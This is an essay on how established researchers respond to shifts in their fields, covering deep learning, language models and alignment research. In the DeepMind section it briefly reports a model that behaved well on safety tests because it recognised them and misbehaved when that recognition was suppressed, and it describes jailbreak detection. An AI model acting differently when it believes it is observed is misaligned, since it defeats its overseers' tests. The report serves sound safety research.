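Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data. In the 2000s its leading researchers mostly used statistical methods. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, was an old idea, but most of the field thought it inelegant and too demanding for the computers of the time. In December 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton presented AlexNet, a deep network that recognised objects in photographs with far fewer errors than rival programs. Hinton was about 65 and had worked on neural networks since the 1970s. The next year, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others founded a deep learning conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The older leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, gradually took up the same topics.

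### Five thousand researchers over twenty years

In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao and colleagues followed the 5,359 scientists who had published at NeurIPS or ICML between 2003 and 2012, tracking their papers at those conferences until 2022. By 2013 they had been publishing for more than a decade on average.

Bao and his co-authors measured persistence by comparing each scientist's new papers in a given year with an equal number of their earlier ones, repeating the random draw of earlier papers a thousand times. Software turned titles and abstracts into lists of numbers that are similar when the texts are similar in meaning. The persistence score runs from 0 to 100, and the average was 41. To measure impact, the researchers ranked each paper by citations against others from the same conference and year, then averaged each scientist's ranks for the year.

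The main estimates use only about 2,700 of the 5,359 scientists, because a persistence score requires papers in at least two different years. These estimates compare each scientist's years with one another, controlling for coauthors, the previous year's performance and field-wide changes.

Scientists published more in years when they stayed close to their earlier work. After 2013, ten extra points of persistence were associated with about 0.28 more papers a year. Persistence had no detectable relation to citation rank before 2013. Afterwards, papers ranked about 2.7 percentile points lower within their conference for each standard deviation of persistence (roughly 15 points), a modest difference.

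The loss was also slow to appear, staying close to zero from 2013 to 2015. It then grew, and by 2022 ten extra points of persistence were associated with a rank 2.8 points lower. Researchers who spent the first three years after AlexNet waiting to see whether deep learning would last therefore had no measurable loss in citations.

Most scientists moved a moderate distance. The table divides the yearly records after 2012 by persistence score. A "top-tenth year" is one in which a scientist's average citation rank was among the highest tenth:

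| Persistence score | Share of yearly records | Share of all papers | Chance of a top-tenth year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0–25** | 13% | 7% | 15% |
| **25–50** | 60% | 42% | 11% |
| **50–75** | 24% | 36% | 6% |
| **75–100** | 4% | 16% | 0.3% |

The last column exaggerates the disadvantage of staying in the same field. A scientist who publishes one paper in a year needs only one success to reach the top tenth, but a scientist who publishes eight must average that well across all of them. The most persistent scientists published about four times as many papers as the average, so they could rarely reach the top tenth.

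Whether staying was a mistake depends on what a scientist wanted. Suppose one researcher publishes four papers at the 45th percentile, and another moves further and publishes two at the 55th. Multiplying papers by rank gives the first 1.8 and the second 1.1. In Bao and colleagues' data, this combined score also rose steadily with persistence. However, the most cited papers at a conference receive many times more citations than the middling ones, a gap that percentile ranks don't reflect, so total citations might favour the people who moved.

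The link between persistence and output is also less certain than the link between persistence and citations. A scientist who publishes ten papers in a year is more likely to return to an old subject in at least one of them than a scientist who publishes one, so high output may itself raise the persistence score. The size of the link depends heavily on the measure. When Bao and his co-authors compared new papers only with those of the preceding five years, one standard deviation more persistence was associated with 0.25 more papers a year. When they compared the mix of topics instead of the texts, the difference was only 0.08. The citation penalty was similar in both cases, at 2.3 and 2.6 points.

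### Who moved least

Bao and colleagues conclude that previously successful scientists and settled teams adapted most slowly. Success here mostly means publishing many papers. One more paper in the previous year was associated with about 3.2 extra points of persistence, while ten more percentile points of citation rank were associated with only 0.15. Larger teams, and teams whose members had often written together, also stayed closer to their earlier work.

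This analysis also compares different years of the same scientist's career, and it covers all twenty years, including the ten before the shift. It shows that scientists stay closer to their old work after a prolific year, but not that prolific scientists resisted deep learning.

Bao and his co-authors split the scientists still publishing after 2013 into a more persistent half and a less persistent half. Before 2013, the more persistent half had published more, by 0.45 standard deviations, and had worked in longer-standing teams, by 0.31 standard deviations. Their papers had ranked only slightly higher. The two halves had almost the same career age, and the more persistent half was if anything slightly younger.

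That is poor support for the idea that older researchers are the ones who resist. Impact did not clearly fall as careers went on either. The estimated change was a tiny fraction of a percentile point per year, and output rose slightly. These last two figures are weak evidence about ageing on their own, because everyone's career age rises by one each calendar year and the conferences were growing at the same time.

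Prolific researchers had the most output to lose by retraining, so their reluctance fits the switching-cost explanation, although habits of thought would produce the same pattern. Some established researchers changed more easily by working with new coauthors, who may have brought the new methods with them. Among scientists who kept publishing, the share of coauthors they had never worked with before rose for several years after 2013.

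A small minority of incumbents led the new field while most of their colleagues carried on with their existing work. Only 65 of the 5,359 submitted a paper to the first ICLR in 2013, but they accounted for about two thirds of the submissions and three quarters of the accepted papers.

Bao and colleagues suggest that a shift like deep learning can open a field to outsiders, as a star scientist's death does, because the shift makes incumbents' expertise less valuable while they are still working. Their data on entry do not show this clearly, since the share of authors at NeurIPS and ICML who had never published there was not significantly higher in the first few years after 2013 than in other years.

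### How well the citation penalty holds up

The first doubt is that people who left may have biased the estimated penalty for persistence. The number of cohort members publishing at the two conferences fell from 1,398 in 2012 to 588 in 2015, and recovered only to 841 by 2022. Some of that fall would be expected anyway, because a single paper in 2012 was enough to join the cohort, and many people with one paper never publish there again. But if persistent scientists who failed stayed while flexible ones who failed left, the estimated penalty would be too large, and the reverse pattern would make it too small.

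The leavers were mainly people who had published little. Once Bao and his co-authors controlled for output, researchers' persistence before 2013 did not predict whether they left. The penalty grew slightly when the team put the leavers back into the data at their own earlier level of impact. It disappeared when the team assigned them no impact, but that assumption is extreme because other scientists kept citing the leavers' earlier papers, though less often than the stayers'.

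The second doubt concerns the popularity of topics. A researcher who kept working on kernel methods, a family of statistical techniques that deep learning displaced, would have a high persistence score, and their citations would fall simply because readers had lost interest in the subject. When Bao and colleagues sorted the papers into 30 topics and ranked each one only against papers on the same topic from the same year, the penalty shrank by about a fifth. Thirty topics is a coarse division of machine learning, so a finer one might have removed more of the penalty.

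In the third and least favourable check, Bao and colleagues paired 926 persistent scientists with 926 less persistent ones who were similar before 2013 in output, citations, coauthors, career age and closeness to deep learning. The persistent scientists published about 0.84 more papers a year afterwards. Their papers ranked about one percentile point lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.34).

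Bao and his co-authors attribute this to limited statistical power, because the comparison gives each scientist a single label for a whole decade. The result is compatible with their main estimate, since the margin of error runs from roughly three points lower to one point higher. The two analyses also make different comparisons. In the main one, the same scientist's papers did better in years when the papers were further from earlier work. The matched one compares flexible scientists with persistent ones, and the flexible ones did at most a little better.

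### Why moving helped here when it usually hurts

Hill and colleagues found a penalty for moving away from earlier work, whereas here the penalty was for staying close to it. Both results can be right, because the effect of a move depends on its destination as well as its distance. After 2012, deep learning was becoming the centre of machine learning, and reviewers and readers were changing their standards accordingly. The benefit of working on deep learning was large and growing, while work on older approaches was losing value.

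Moving to deep learning was also a smaller change of field than it looks. Hill and colleagues measured pivots by the journals and conferences that papers cite. A researcher who gave up kernel methods for neural networks would have kept citing NeurIPS and ICML, so the switch would have counted as a small pivot. The steepest losses in their study came from much larger pivots.

Finally, NeurIPS and ICML reject most weak papers, so a failed attempt at deep learning would often be missing from the data. Suppose a researcher called Mendes publishes three papers a year on older methods, all at the 47th percentile. She then switches to deep learning and writes three papers. NeurIPS accepts two, which reach the 55th percentile, and the third appears in a minor journal and ranks at the 5th. In the data on the two conferences, her average rank has risen from 47 to 55 and her output has fallen from three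 papers to two. In a study of all papers, her average rank has fallen to 38. The conference data therefore record the harm from her move as lost output instead of lower rank.

Bao and colleagues expect a smaller penalty for staying put in fields that change more slowly than machine learning, where industry accelerated the shift to deep learning and research appears at fast conferences with quick turnover of citations. Scientists also have to decide before they know whether moving or staying will be penalized. In 2013, a machine learning researcher could reasonably have expected the ordinary pivot penalty to apply.

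### Language researchers and large language models

Natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, then went through its own upheaval. In 2018 Google released BERT, which broke records on many language tasks. OpenAI's GPT-3 followed in 2020 and ChatGPT in November 2022. These are large language models, neural networks trained on vast amounts of text, and they could suddenly do much of what language researchers had been building specialised programs to do. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Fleisig and colleagues, 2024) compares the resulting "existential crisis" with an era that began in 2005 with the arrival of large models based on counting word sequences, so the oldest researchers had been through something similar.

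Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former language researchers about the period. Some senior researchers underrated the new systems. In 2017, a reading group at the University of Texas discussed the transformer, the network design behind these systems. Professor Ray Mooney found it only "sort of interesting", while his doctoral student Nazneen Rajani thought it looked like a turning point. Mooney still thinks it is conceptually the wrong model of language, but accepts that it can do amazing things with enough data.

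Scepticism did not follow age closely, however. Liam Dugan was a doctoral student in 2022 when he read a survey that asked whether simply making models larger would solve the field's problems. He thought the believers sounded "like nutcases". Sam Bowman, by then a professor at New York University, had already concluded from test results that scale was what mattered. Christopher Potts, a Stanford professor, gave GPT-3 some logic questions to prove to his group that it was a party trick, but then had to admit it was much more. The linguist Emily Bender still believes that the turn to chatbots is a dead end.

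The interviews also suggest who was most exposed to the change. Christopher Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania found that GPT-3 would probably let him reproduce a student's five years of work in a month, and described a "career-existential crisis". But he had tenure, which he says helps. Some doctoral students formed support groups, and those already writing dissertations had to change direction abruptly. Young mathematicians may have felt similar pressure after the Soviet influx. The interviews cannot show how common these reactions were, because they cover only nineteen people, chosen by journalists and looking back over several years.

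*The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences* (Jurgens, 2026) followed 4,181 established researchers who had written mainly about language between 2015 and 2020 and were still publishing on it between 2021 and 2026. Language conferences accounted for nearly 80 percent of their papers until 2020, but that share fell to 63 percent by 2025. The share at general machine learning conferences, such as NeurIPS and ICLR, rose from about 4 percent in 2015 to 31 percent in 2025.

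Career age made no reliable difference. Between the two six-year periods, the share of papers at general machine learning conferences rose by 7.4 percentage points among researchers with a career age of up to 3 years in 2020, 8.7 points at 4 to 8 years, 10.5 at 9 to 15 years and 7.3 among those with longer careers. The most highly cited quarter of researchers moved into machine learning conferences just as much as the least cited quarter. They also kept more of their papers at language conferences, and gave up papers at broad AI conferences instead.

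Jurgens estimates that between half and three fifths of the rise in publishing at machine learning conferences came from researchers submitting the same kinds of work to a different conference, and the rest from new topics. Papers at machine learning conferences received about 75 percent more citations than similar papers at language conferences, which gave researchers a reason to switch, although Jurgens does not claim that the conference caused the difference. The study excludes 1,222 researchers who met the other conditions but published no language paper after 2020, some of whom may have been unable or unwilling to adapt.

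Newcomers also moved away from language conferences. Among people who began publishing on language in 2019, 84 percent placed most of their first three papers at these conferences, compared with 74 percent of those who began in 2024. The figures for newcomers and established researchers measure slightly different things, but they give no evidence that only newcomers changed.

Researchers' opinions changed less than their behaviour. Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, surveyed 303 researchers from language processing and related fields two years after ChatGPT appeared, and only 29 percent regarded current systems as intelligent. Researchers can study these systems every day without considering them intelligent. Planck, conversely, accepted quantum theory without working on its later development.

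Respondents to the survey in *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (2025) expected active learning to remain relevant and to benefit from language models. In this older technique, a program chooses which examples people should label. The respondents may be right or may be defending their own expertise, and the survey cannot show which. Such surveys are also small. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) had 155 respondents and reports that recent surveys in the field had between 135 and 327. It also warns that its volunteers were probably more worried about the subject than most.

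### How much of the new work came from outsiders

Outsiders were important in both developing and using large language models. Bowman told Quanta Magazine that GPT-3 did not really come from the language research community, which regarded the people scaling up models in industry as outsiders. Once the models existed, researchers from many other fields began to use them.

Movva, Balachandar and colleagues (2023), in *Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research*, examined 16,979 preprints about language models from January 2018 to September 2023. In 2023, 49.5 percent of first authors had never written a paper on language processing, up from 41 percent in 2022. Among last authors, who are usually the senior members of a team, the share rose from 29 to 39 percent, so the newcomers included many established scientists.

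About 57 percent of the new first authors had an earlier preprint on another subject, most often computer vision or machine learning, and the rest seem to have been beginners. Scientists who had moved from other fields therefore made up a little over a quarter of all first authors in 2023. The count also covers papers that merely used a chatbot, because the search terms included "ChatGPT".

Most of these outsiders wrote about images, software, security and the natural sciences, while experienced language researchers wrote more about how the models reason and how to evaluate them. The outsiders did not take over the language researchers' old questions, as newcomers did in subfields whose star scientists had died. *Adapting to LLMs* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar division among 7,106 researchers, with outsiders doing more applied work across disciplines. Using a language model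 in one's own field requires much less retraining than learning to build one, which may explain why so many could enter so quickly.

The field had also been growing for decades. According to *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), 715 people published at the main natural language processing conferences and journals in 1980, and 17,829 did in 2022. Jurgens counts about 975 papers there in 2015 and more than 8,700 in 2025. If every author from 2015 had kept their old methods and published at the same rate, their work would have made up only about a ninth of the total ten years later. A field that grows this fast can change direction while its established researchers are still alive and unconvinced.

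## Who leads alignment research and how its early specialists have changed direction

Alignment research aims to make AI systems act as intended, and it ranges from mathematical theories of rational agents to experiments on what happens inside a language model. Only a few dozen people worked on it as late as 2015, whereas machine learning had thousands of established researchers when deep learning arrived. Most counts of the field are of *AI safety*, which also covers misuse, security and often policy, so they include many people who do not work on alignment.

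### The early specialists

An *early specialist* is someone who worked mainly on alignment before about 2016, when the field was still small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that there were about 50 full-time technical researchers in 2015. A reader who was around then guessed at most 30, and the author agreed that 50 was too high.

Two institutions employed many of the early alignment specialists. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the field's central ideas to Yudkowsky and Bostrom. They credit a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, with turning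 those ideas into technical problems, such as how to stop a system from exploiting loopholes in its reward.

Several of the people who wrote that paper now hold influential positions. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, and Chris Olah works there on *interpretability*, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Jacob Steinhardt leads a research group at Berkeley, and Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center in 2021. In the field's first years, all four advised Open Philanthropy, its main charitable funder. They came from machine learning or theoretical computer science rather than Bostrom's or Yudkowsky's institutes, so the field's early specialists did not all belong to one school of thought.

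The people who run alignment teams today often entered the field slightly later. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes Jan Leike, who finished his doctorate in 2016, as leading Anthropic's Alignment Science team. Evan Hubinger worked at MIRI before he joined Anthropic, and *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes him as an alignment science lead there.

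### How large the field has become

According to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025 and another 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. The same author's figures for 2022 were 300 and 100. Even if nobody left, about half of the technical researchers and 64 percent of the whole field arrived within those three years. If thirty early specialists had all stayed, they would make up less than 3 percent of the 2025 total.

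The shares of newcomers are rough, because they would be higher if some researchers had left the field and lower if the author missed some people in 2022. The author's revised method implies about 390 technical researchers in 2022, which would cut the minimum share of technical newcomers to 36 percent. But that method assumes that every organisation always had as many staff as it has now, so it overstates earlier staff numbers.

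The author's list of organisations gives another view of how new the field is. Adding up its estimates for the technical organisations still active in 2025 gives these totals:

| When the organisation began | Technical staff in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Before 2016** | 36 | 6% |
| **2016 to 2020** | 98 | 16% |
| **2021 to 2022** | 227 | 38% |
| **2023 to 2025** | 243 | 40% |

Thirty of the 36 people in the first row work at Google DeepMind, whose safety team is younger than the company. The Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024, and the author treats MIRI's technical work as ending that year too. The early institutions have almost disappeared from technical research, but their people still work in it, so a new organisation can have experienced staff. Owain Evans, for example, left the Future of Humanity Institute and now leads a small group called Truthful AI.

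The author estimated staff numbers from team pages, LinkedIn and publications, and calls the figures intuitive guesses. The columnist Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, counted safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives her total as roughly 373 out of more than 11,000 employees. About 200 of them were at OpenAI, where the 2025 list has 25 people, including those who work on governance. Some of that gap could be hiring, but most of it probably comes from different ideas of what safety work is. ETO, a research observatory at Georgetown University, notes in *How we define AI safety tools* that the field has no widely accepted standard for what counts.

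Publication data show a much larger field with a small core. Roytburg and Miller searched the proceedings of 12 conferences from 2020 to 2025 for papers on AI safety or AI ethics, using keywords and then a language model. They found 20,690 authors, of whom only 4,564, or 22 percent, had written more than one such paper. Some of the rest had only just started, and the keywords were broad, but most people who publish on these subjects seem to work mainly in other areas.

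Visitors to the field also account for a growing share of its papers. A language model classified 0.3 percent of the papers accepted at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR as AI safety in 2019, and 8.3 percent in 2026. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a visible link to a specialist safety organisation or funder, compared with only about 150 of roughly 950 in 2026.

Rapid turnover is normal in computer science. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) reports that new entrants made up about two thirds of the authors who posted computer science preprints in 2025, while more than half of the 2021 authors posted nothing in 2025. But about nine in ten of the most productive authors in 2025 were already active in 2021. If alignment research is similar, a headcount will understate how much of the work comes from established researchers.

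Many newcomers enter through fellowships, which were expected to train between 2,000 and 2,500 people in 2026, about twice the field's headcount a year earlier. MATS (2026) advertised a ten-week programme for that autumn in which fellows work under researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and elsewhere. Established researchers therefore influence what newcomers learn first. Garg, in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (2026), treats each fellowship project as a bet by its mentor on what is worth studying. It is much less clear how many fellows stay. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* draws on records of more than 600 alumni but does not establish what share still work in the field one, two or three years later.

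### What alignment researchers think of their own field

In early 2024, AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, asked about 125 alignment researchers to rate statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that respondents generally did not think current research was on track to solve alignment or that it covered the range of plausible approaches well.

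The write-up gives no percentages for this result. AE Studio now reports on its website that under 10 percent of alignment researchers expect current methods to succeed before the arrival of AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. The example statement has no such deadline, although Berg and colleagues mention one when they discuss the result. A researcher who expects success in forty years and AGI in ten could agree with the statement without the deadline but reject it with the deadline added.

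AE Studio recruited almost all its survey respondents through a post on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the early alignment community met. The company offered to donate to alignment organisations for each response in its call for participants, *Survey for alignment researchers*. Most respondents were under 30, about 40 percent had been involved for two years or more, and 18 percent said they led or helped to lead an organisation. Volunteers from one website may differ from researchers who never read it. AE Studio also has an interest in the survey's result, because it works on what it calls neglected approaches and Berg and colleagues use the result to argue for them.

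Some of the doubters did not want to abandon the popular approaches. Respondents were most enthusiastic about interpretability and *evaluations* (tests of what AI systems can and will do), and least enthusiastic about theoretical work of the kind that MIRI had pioneered. Berg and colleagues suspect that researchers favour interpretability and evaluations because progress there is quick, measurable and prestigious. A researcher could also reasonably think that these are the best available approaches and still expect them to fall short.

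The poll cannot show whether early specialists are more attached to old approaches than newcomers. About 50 respondents had been involved for two years or more, and those who started before 2016 would be a small part of that group. The anonymised data are public, so anyone could compare respondents by time in the field, but with so few people they could detect only a large difference.

### Why published changes of mind are a biased sample

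No survey has followed the early specialists over time, so the remaining evidence is individual cases. These show that people in the field change direction, but they are little help in estimating how often, because people who change have more to explain than people who carry on and so are more likely to leave a record. An organisation funded by donations, for example, has to tell its donors why it is doing something new.

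Suppose ten of thirty early specialists change direction. Seven of the ten write about it, while only four of the other twenty write about why they are staying. A reader who counts only the published statements would find that 7 of 11 changed direction, or 64 percent, when the true figure is 33 percent.

Stated reasons are also weaker evidence than dates. Researchers know their own reasons best, but they choose which ones to publish and write about them after making the decision.

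### MIRI gives up on research as its main task

MIRI has changed direction five times, according to its strategy update of 4 January 2024. Its founders first wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky concluded that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. From about 2006 it focused on building a community of people who cared about the risks of AI, and from 2013 on *agent foundations*, the mathematics of how an ideal reasoner would behave. In 2017 it began a new research programme that needed much more engineering.

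In December 2020, Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote that this programme had "largely failed", since neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. MIRI spent the next two years looking for alternatives. The 2024 update announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research, and that MIRI's main aim was now an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) then described public communication and policy change as its "new top priority".

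MIRI said it changed direction because it had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, and because the public and politicians had taken its warnings more seriously in 2023 than it expected. Most of its researchers answered an internal poll that autumn, and their median estimate was that AGI would arrive in nine years.

Having few years left gave Lind, the scientist near retirement in the earlier example, a reason to stay in his field, but it gave MIRI a reason to leave. Lind's old research produced something every year, whereas MIRI expected its research to be worth little unless it succeeded before smarter-than-human AI arrived.

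A footnote to the update records one person's dissent, an argument from field-specific expertise. The dissenter agreed that a push on policy could help in the short term, but thought that MIRI had a greater advantage in research and should keep a substantial focus on it, with more experimental work. A reader also questioned whether staff MIRI had hired for technical skill could do policy work. MIRI dealt with this partly by creating new teams. In December 2024, a member of its communications staff, replying to Roko on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote that some alignment research continued, "though much less than before".

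MIRI's leaders gave up their method but still hold that controlling an AI smarter than people is extraordinarily hard. The update describes most of the field's other work as missing the core difficulties or assuming them away. Leike disagrees. He told Transformer that developers "can evolve our mitigations and safeguards incrementally with our models", so they need not get everything right at the first attempt. In Planck's terms, MIRI's leaders have changed what they do without accepting their opponents' theory. That is neither stubbornness nor proof of open-mindedness, since they may be right about the difficulty.

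### Google DeepMind's retreat from sparse autoencoders

The clearest case of researchers dropping an approach because of a test involves sparse autoencoders, which come from a younger part of the field. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite the numbers inside a language model as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. They hope each entry will correspond to one concept a person would recognise, such as a city or a lie. The technique became popular after Anthropic published striking results with it in October 2023, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on it.

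The team then tested whether it was useful, and Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the results in March 2025. They tried to use it to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including requests disguised with *jailbreaks*, tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training. For comparison they used a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers, with weights fitted to labelled examples. They trained both kinds of detector on about 4,000 examples and tested them on 3,850 others, which came from different sources and used different jailbreaks.

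They had expected the autoencoders to do better on unfamiliar examples, because accidental patterns should be less likely to mislead a detector built from a few meaningful concepts. Instead, the simple probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A detector using one dictionary entry could not fit the training examples. One using about twenty entries could, but it did clearly worse on the new examples, and further training the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap.

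Smith and colleagues said that this result alone would not have changed their plans, but other groups had reported similar disappointments. They decided to put basic research on autoencoders aside "for the moment" and suggested that the field had over-invested in them. They kept the tool for some purposes. For example, it had helped them notice that the harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, which a detector could have used to tell them apart.

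By the end of 2025 the team had gone further. In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it said it had given up trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. Instead, it would work on concrete safety problems and test each method against simple alternatives. It admitted to "significant tactical errors" in its autoencoder work, which it thought would have gone faster if it had run such tests from the start.

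One of its examples involved Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which never misbehaved on the company's existing tests because it had become better at recognising them. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed an internal pattern linked to that recognition, the model misbehaved about 8 percent of the time. They had found the pattern using a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoders had done no better.

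The team, led by Neel Nanda, says that its new work is no longer really the old kind of interpretability, but that the skills carry over, particularly handling a model's internals and testing rival explanations of its behaviour. This makes the move much easier than a complete change of field. In 2025 Nanda told Robert Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that the most ambitious version of the research programme was probably dead. Nanda is one of the subfield's founders, but had worked in it for only about four years. His case suggests that leading a field does not prevent someone from giving up its main hope, at least when the field is young and a clear test is available. It is weak evidence of how he would have reacted after thirty years in the field.

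### Researchers who kept to their approach

Some interpretability researchers saw the same results and did not change direction. *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, by the researcher who writes as agarriga, discusses one of the most embarrassing findings, that the usual method of producing and labelling dictionary entries seemed to work as well on an untrained network as on a trained one. In agarriga's view, the fault is probably mostly in the automatic labelling, which depends on how specifically an AI can describe each entry and should improve as AI does. In small networks where researchers know which concepts are in the inputs, autoencoders did distinguish trained networks from untrained ones.

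This defence is reasonable, but supporters of a failing approach can nearly always make one like it. The test is whether the results improve as the labelling improves.

Vanessa Kosoy, who began publishing mathematical work on alignment in the mid-2010s, is a better example of an early specialist who has persisted. She set out a "learning-theoretic" agenda in 2018 and was still developing it in a 2023 progress report. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists her organisation, CORAL, as active with two staff. Kosoy wants a general mathematical theory of learning agents that lets researchers state alignment as a precise problem and judge proposed solutions by what they can prove about them. On this view, it is not enough for a method to work in experiments on today's systems, because nobody can say when it will stop working.

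Kosoy's theory is still incomplete and makes few predictions about current systems, so no test like the DeepMind team's could have changed her mind. This also makes her persistence hard for outsiders to judge. She may be correctly pursuing a long project that others were too impatient to fund, or she may be underrating the experimental work that most newcomers do. MIRI's leaders faced the same choice with related mathematics and mostly stopped, so training in the same tradition does not determine whether someone will continue.

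### Hinton and Bengio turn to AI risk

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were established deep learning researchers, not early alignment specialists, and took up the risks of AI late in their careers. Hinton left Google in May 2023, aged 75, saying he wanted to speak freely about the dangers. He told the *New York Times* that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. He also said that digital systems have an advantage over brains, because many copies of one model can learn different things and share them immediately.

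Yoshua Bengio was 59 when he signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. He told the BBC that he would have put safety ahead of usefulness if he had realised how quickly AI would develop. That August he wrote on his blog that researchers find it psychologically hard to accept that their life's work could be dangerous. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that tries to build AI systems without goals of their own.

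Hinton changed his opinion and became a public advocate, which needed no retraining, while Bengio also changed what he worked on. Both had won the Turing Award, so neither had much to lose professionally. They resemble the Fields medallists who moved to unfamiliar topics and the senior geologists who endorsed continental drift before it was professionally safe. But Yann LeCun, who shared the award with them and is a few years older than Bengio, has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI threatens human survival, so security may have allowed Hinton and Bengio to speak but does not explain their views.

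MIRI thought their statements had been pivotal in making machine learning researchers take the risk of extinction more seriously, and cited that shift among its reasons for turning to policy. If MIRI is right, two eminent scientists, one in his late fifties and the other in his seventies, helped make a neglected subject respectable.

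## Whether these findings carry over to alignment research

AE Studio thinks alignment researchers have become too cautious because the field is now respectable enough to build a career in. In a 2024 essay, the company applied Planck's remark to alignment, arguing that peer review, grant decisions and academic rank reward small advances within an accepted framework. People who join the field want to help, but they also want to protect their prospects, so many choose fairly established areas. Yet most of the researchers AE Studio had polled did not expect such work to solve the central problem in time. The company expects the most important ideas to come from people willing to pursue something that sounds ridiculous at first.

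Planck's remark doesn't fit this argument well. AE Studio was describing ambitious people, most of them young, who crowd into the same topics, and they could choose differently without an older generation dying first. The approach of MIRI's founders had also already lost influence while they were alive and still arguing, since theoretical work of the kind MIRI pioneered was the least popular in AE Studio's survey.

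### The replies

A mathematician who replied to the essay accepted that traditionalists sometimes block good ideas, but thought that most of the exciting claims experts dismiss turn out to be false. Examples included neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light and a supposed room-temperature superconductor. The mathematician compared criticism to an immune system, which must sometimes overreact if it is doing its job, and wanted better ways of telling promise from hype rather than lower standards. Another participant thought the real problem was mockery, and that scientists who try something bold and fail are less likely to get more funding than failed entrepreneurs are.

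Suppose that 2 of every 100 strange ideas are right. A strict funder backs one of the two, along with 5 of the 98 wrong ones. A looser funder backs both, along with 30 wrong ones, so funding the second right idea means wasting 25 more grants. AE Studio could reasonably answer that missing a breakthrough in alignment would be far worse than wasting those grants. But a wrong idea about alignment can also do harm beyond the wasted money, if it leads a developer to believe that an unsafe system is safe. AE Studio also has an interest in the looser standard, since the essay ended by inviting people with unusual ideas to work on them at the company.

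### How alignment compares with the fields researchers have studied

In the table, *resistance* means that established researchers reject better approaches, and *closure* means that other people stay out of a topic, whether or not its leaders welcome new ideas.

| Condition | Does it hold in alignment? | Likely effect | Evidence for the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A few eminent people dominate** | Partly | More closure | Weak, from the life sciences |
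| **Authors collaborate in tight groups** | Probably, in the core | More closure | Weak, from the life sciences |
| **One funder provides most grants** | Yes, though less so in 2026 | More closure | Weak, and partly anecdotal |
| **Research needs scarce equipment** | For some topics | More closure | One company's statement |
| **The field is young** | Yes | Less resistance | Moderate, from several cases |
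| **Companies employ many researchers, without tenure** | Yes | Could go either way | Mixed, from universities |
| **Early specialists have short careers** | Mostly | Less resistance, but no less closure | Moderate |

The best-known people in alignment research write only a small share of its papers, but they run teams, train newcomers and advise funders. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises a 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues of the AI safety community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. The ethnography described a close-knit community that relies heavily on trust and reputation, in which a small group has outsized influence on policy. However, influence on policy does not imply control over what other people research, and the field is clearly open to newcomers, since its technical staff roughly doubled in three years. Outsiders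 in the life sciences seem to have stayed away because they expected a star to beat them, whereas eminent alignment researchers recruit newcomers. If these researchers deter others at all, it is probably from working on certain topics, which headcounts cannot show.

MIRI's retreat from research would allow a rough test. If its presence had discouraged outsiders, papers on agent foundations by people with no link to MIRI should have increased after it withdrew. Nobody seems to have counted them. The test would be less clean than one based on a star scientist's sudden death, because MIRI withdrew out of pessimism, which could itself have discouraged outsiders.

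Roytburg and Miller measured how separate AI safety research is from AI ethics. They found that 83.1 percent of collaborations among people who write on either subject stay within one of the two communities, and that 73.5 percent of safety researchers' collaborations are with other safety specialists. About 5 percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of the connections between the two communities. Azoulay and colleagues instead measured how often a scientist's coauthors also write with one another. Roytburg and Miller also left out everyone with only one paper, more than three quarters of the authors, so their network omits most of the people who could show that the field is open.

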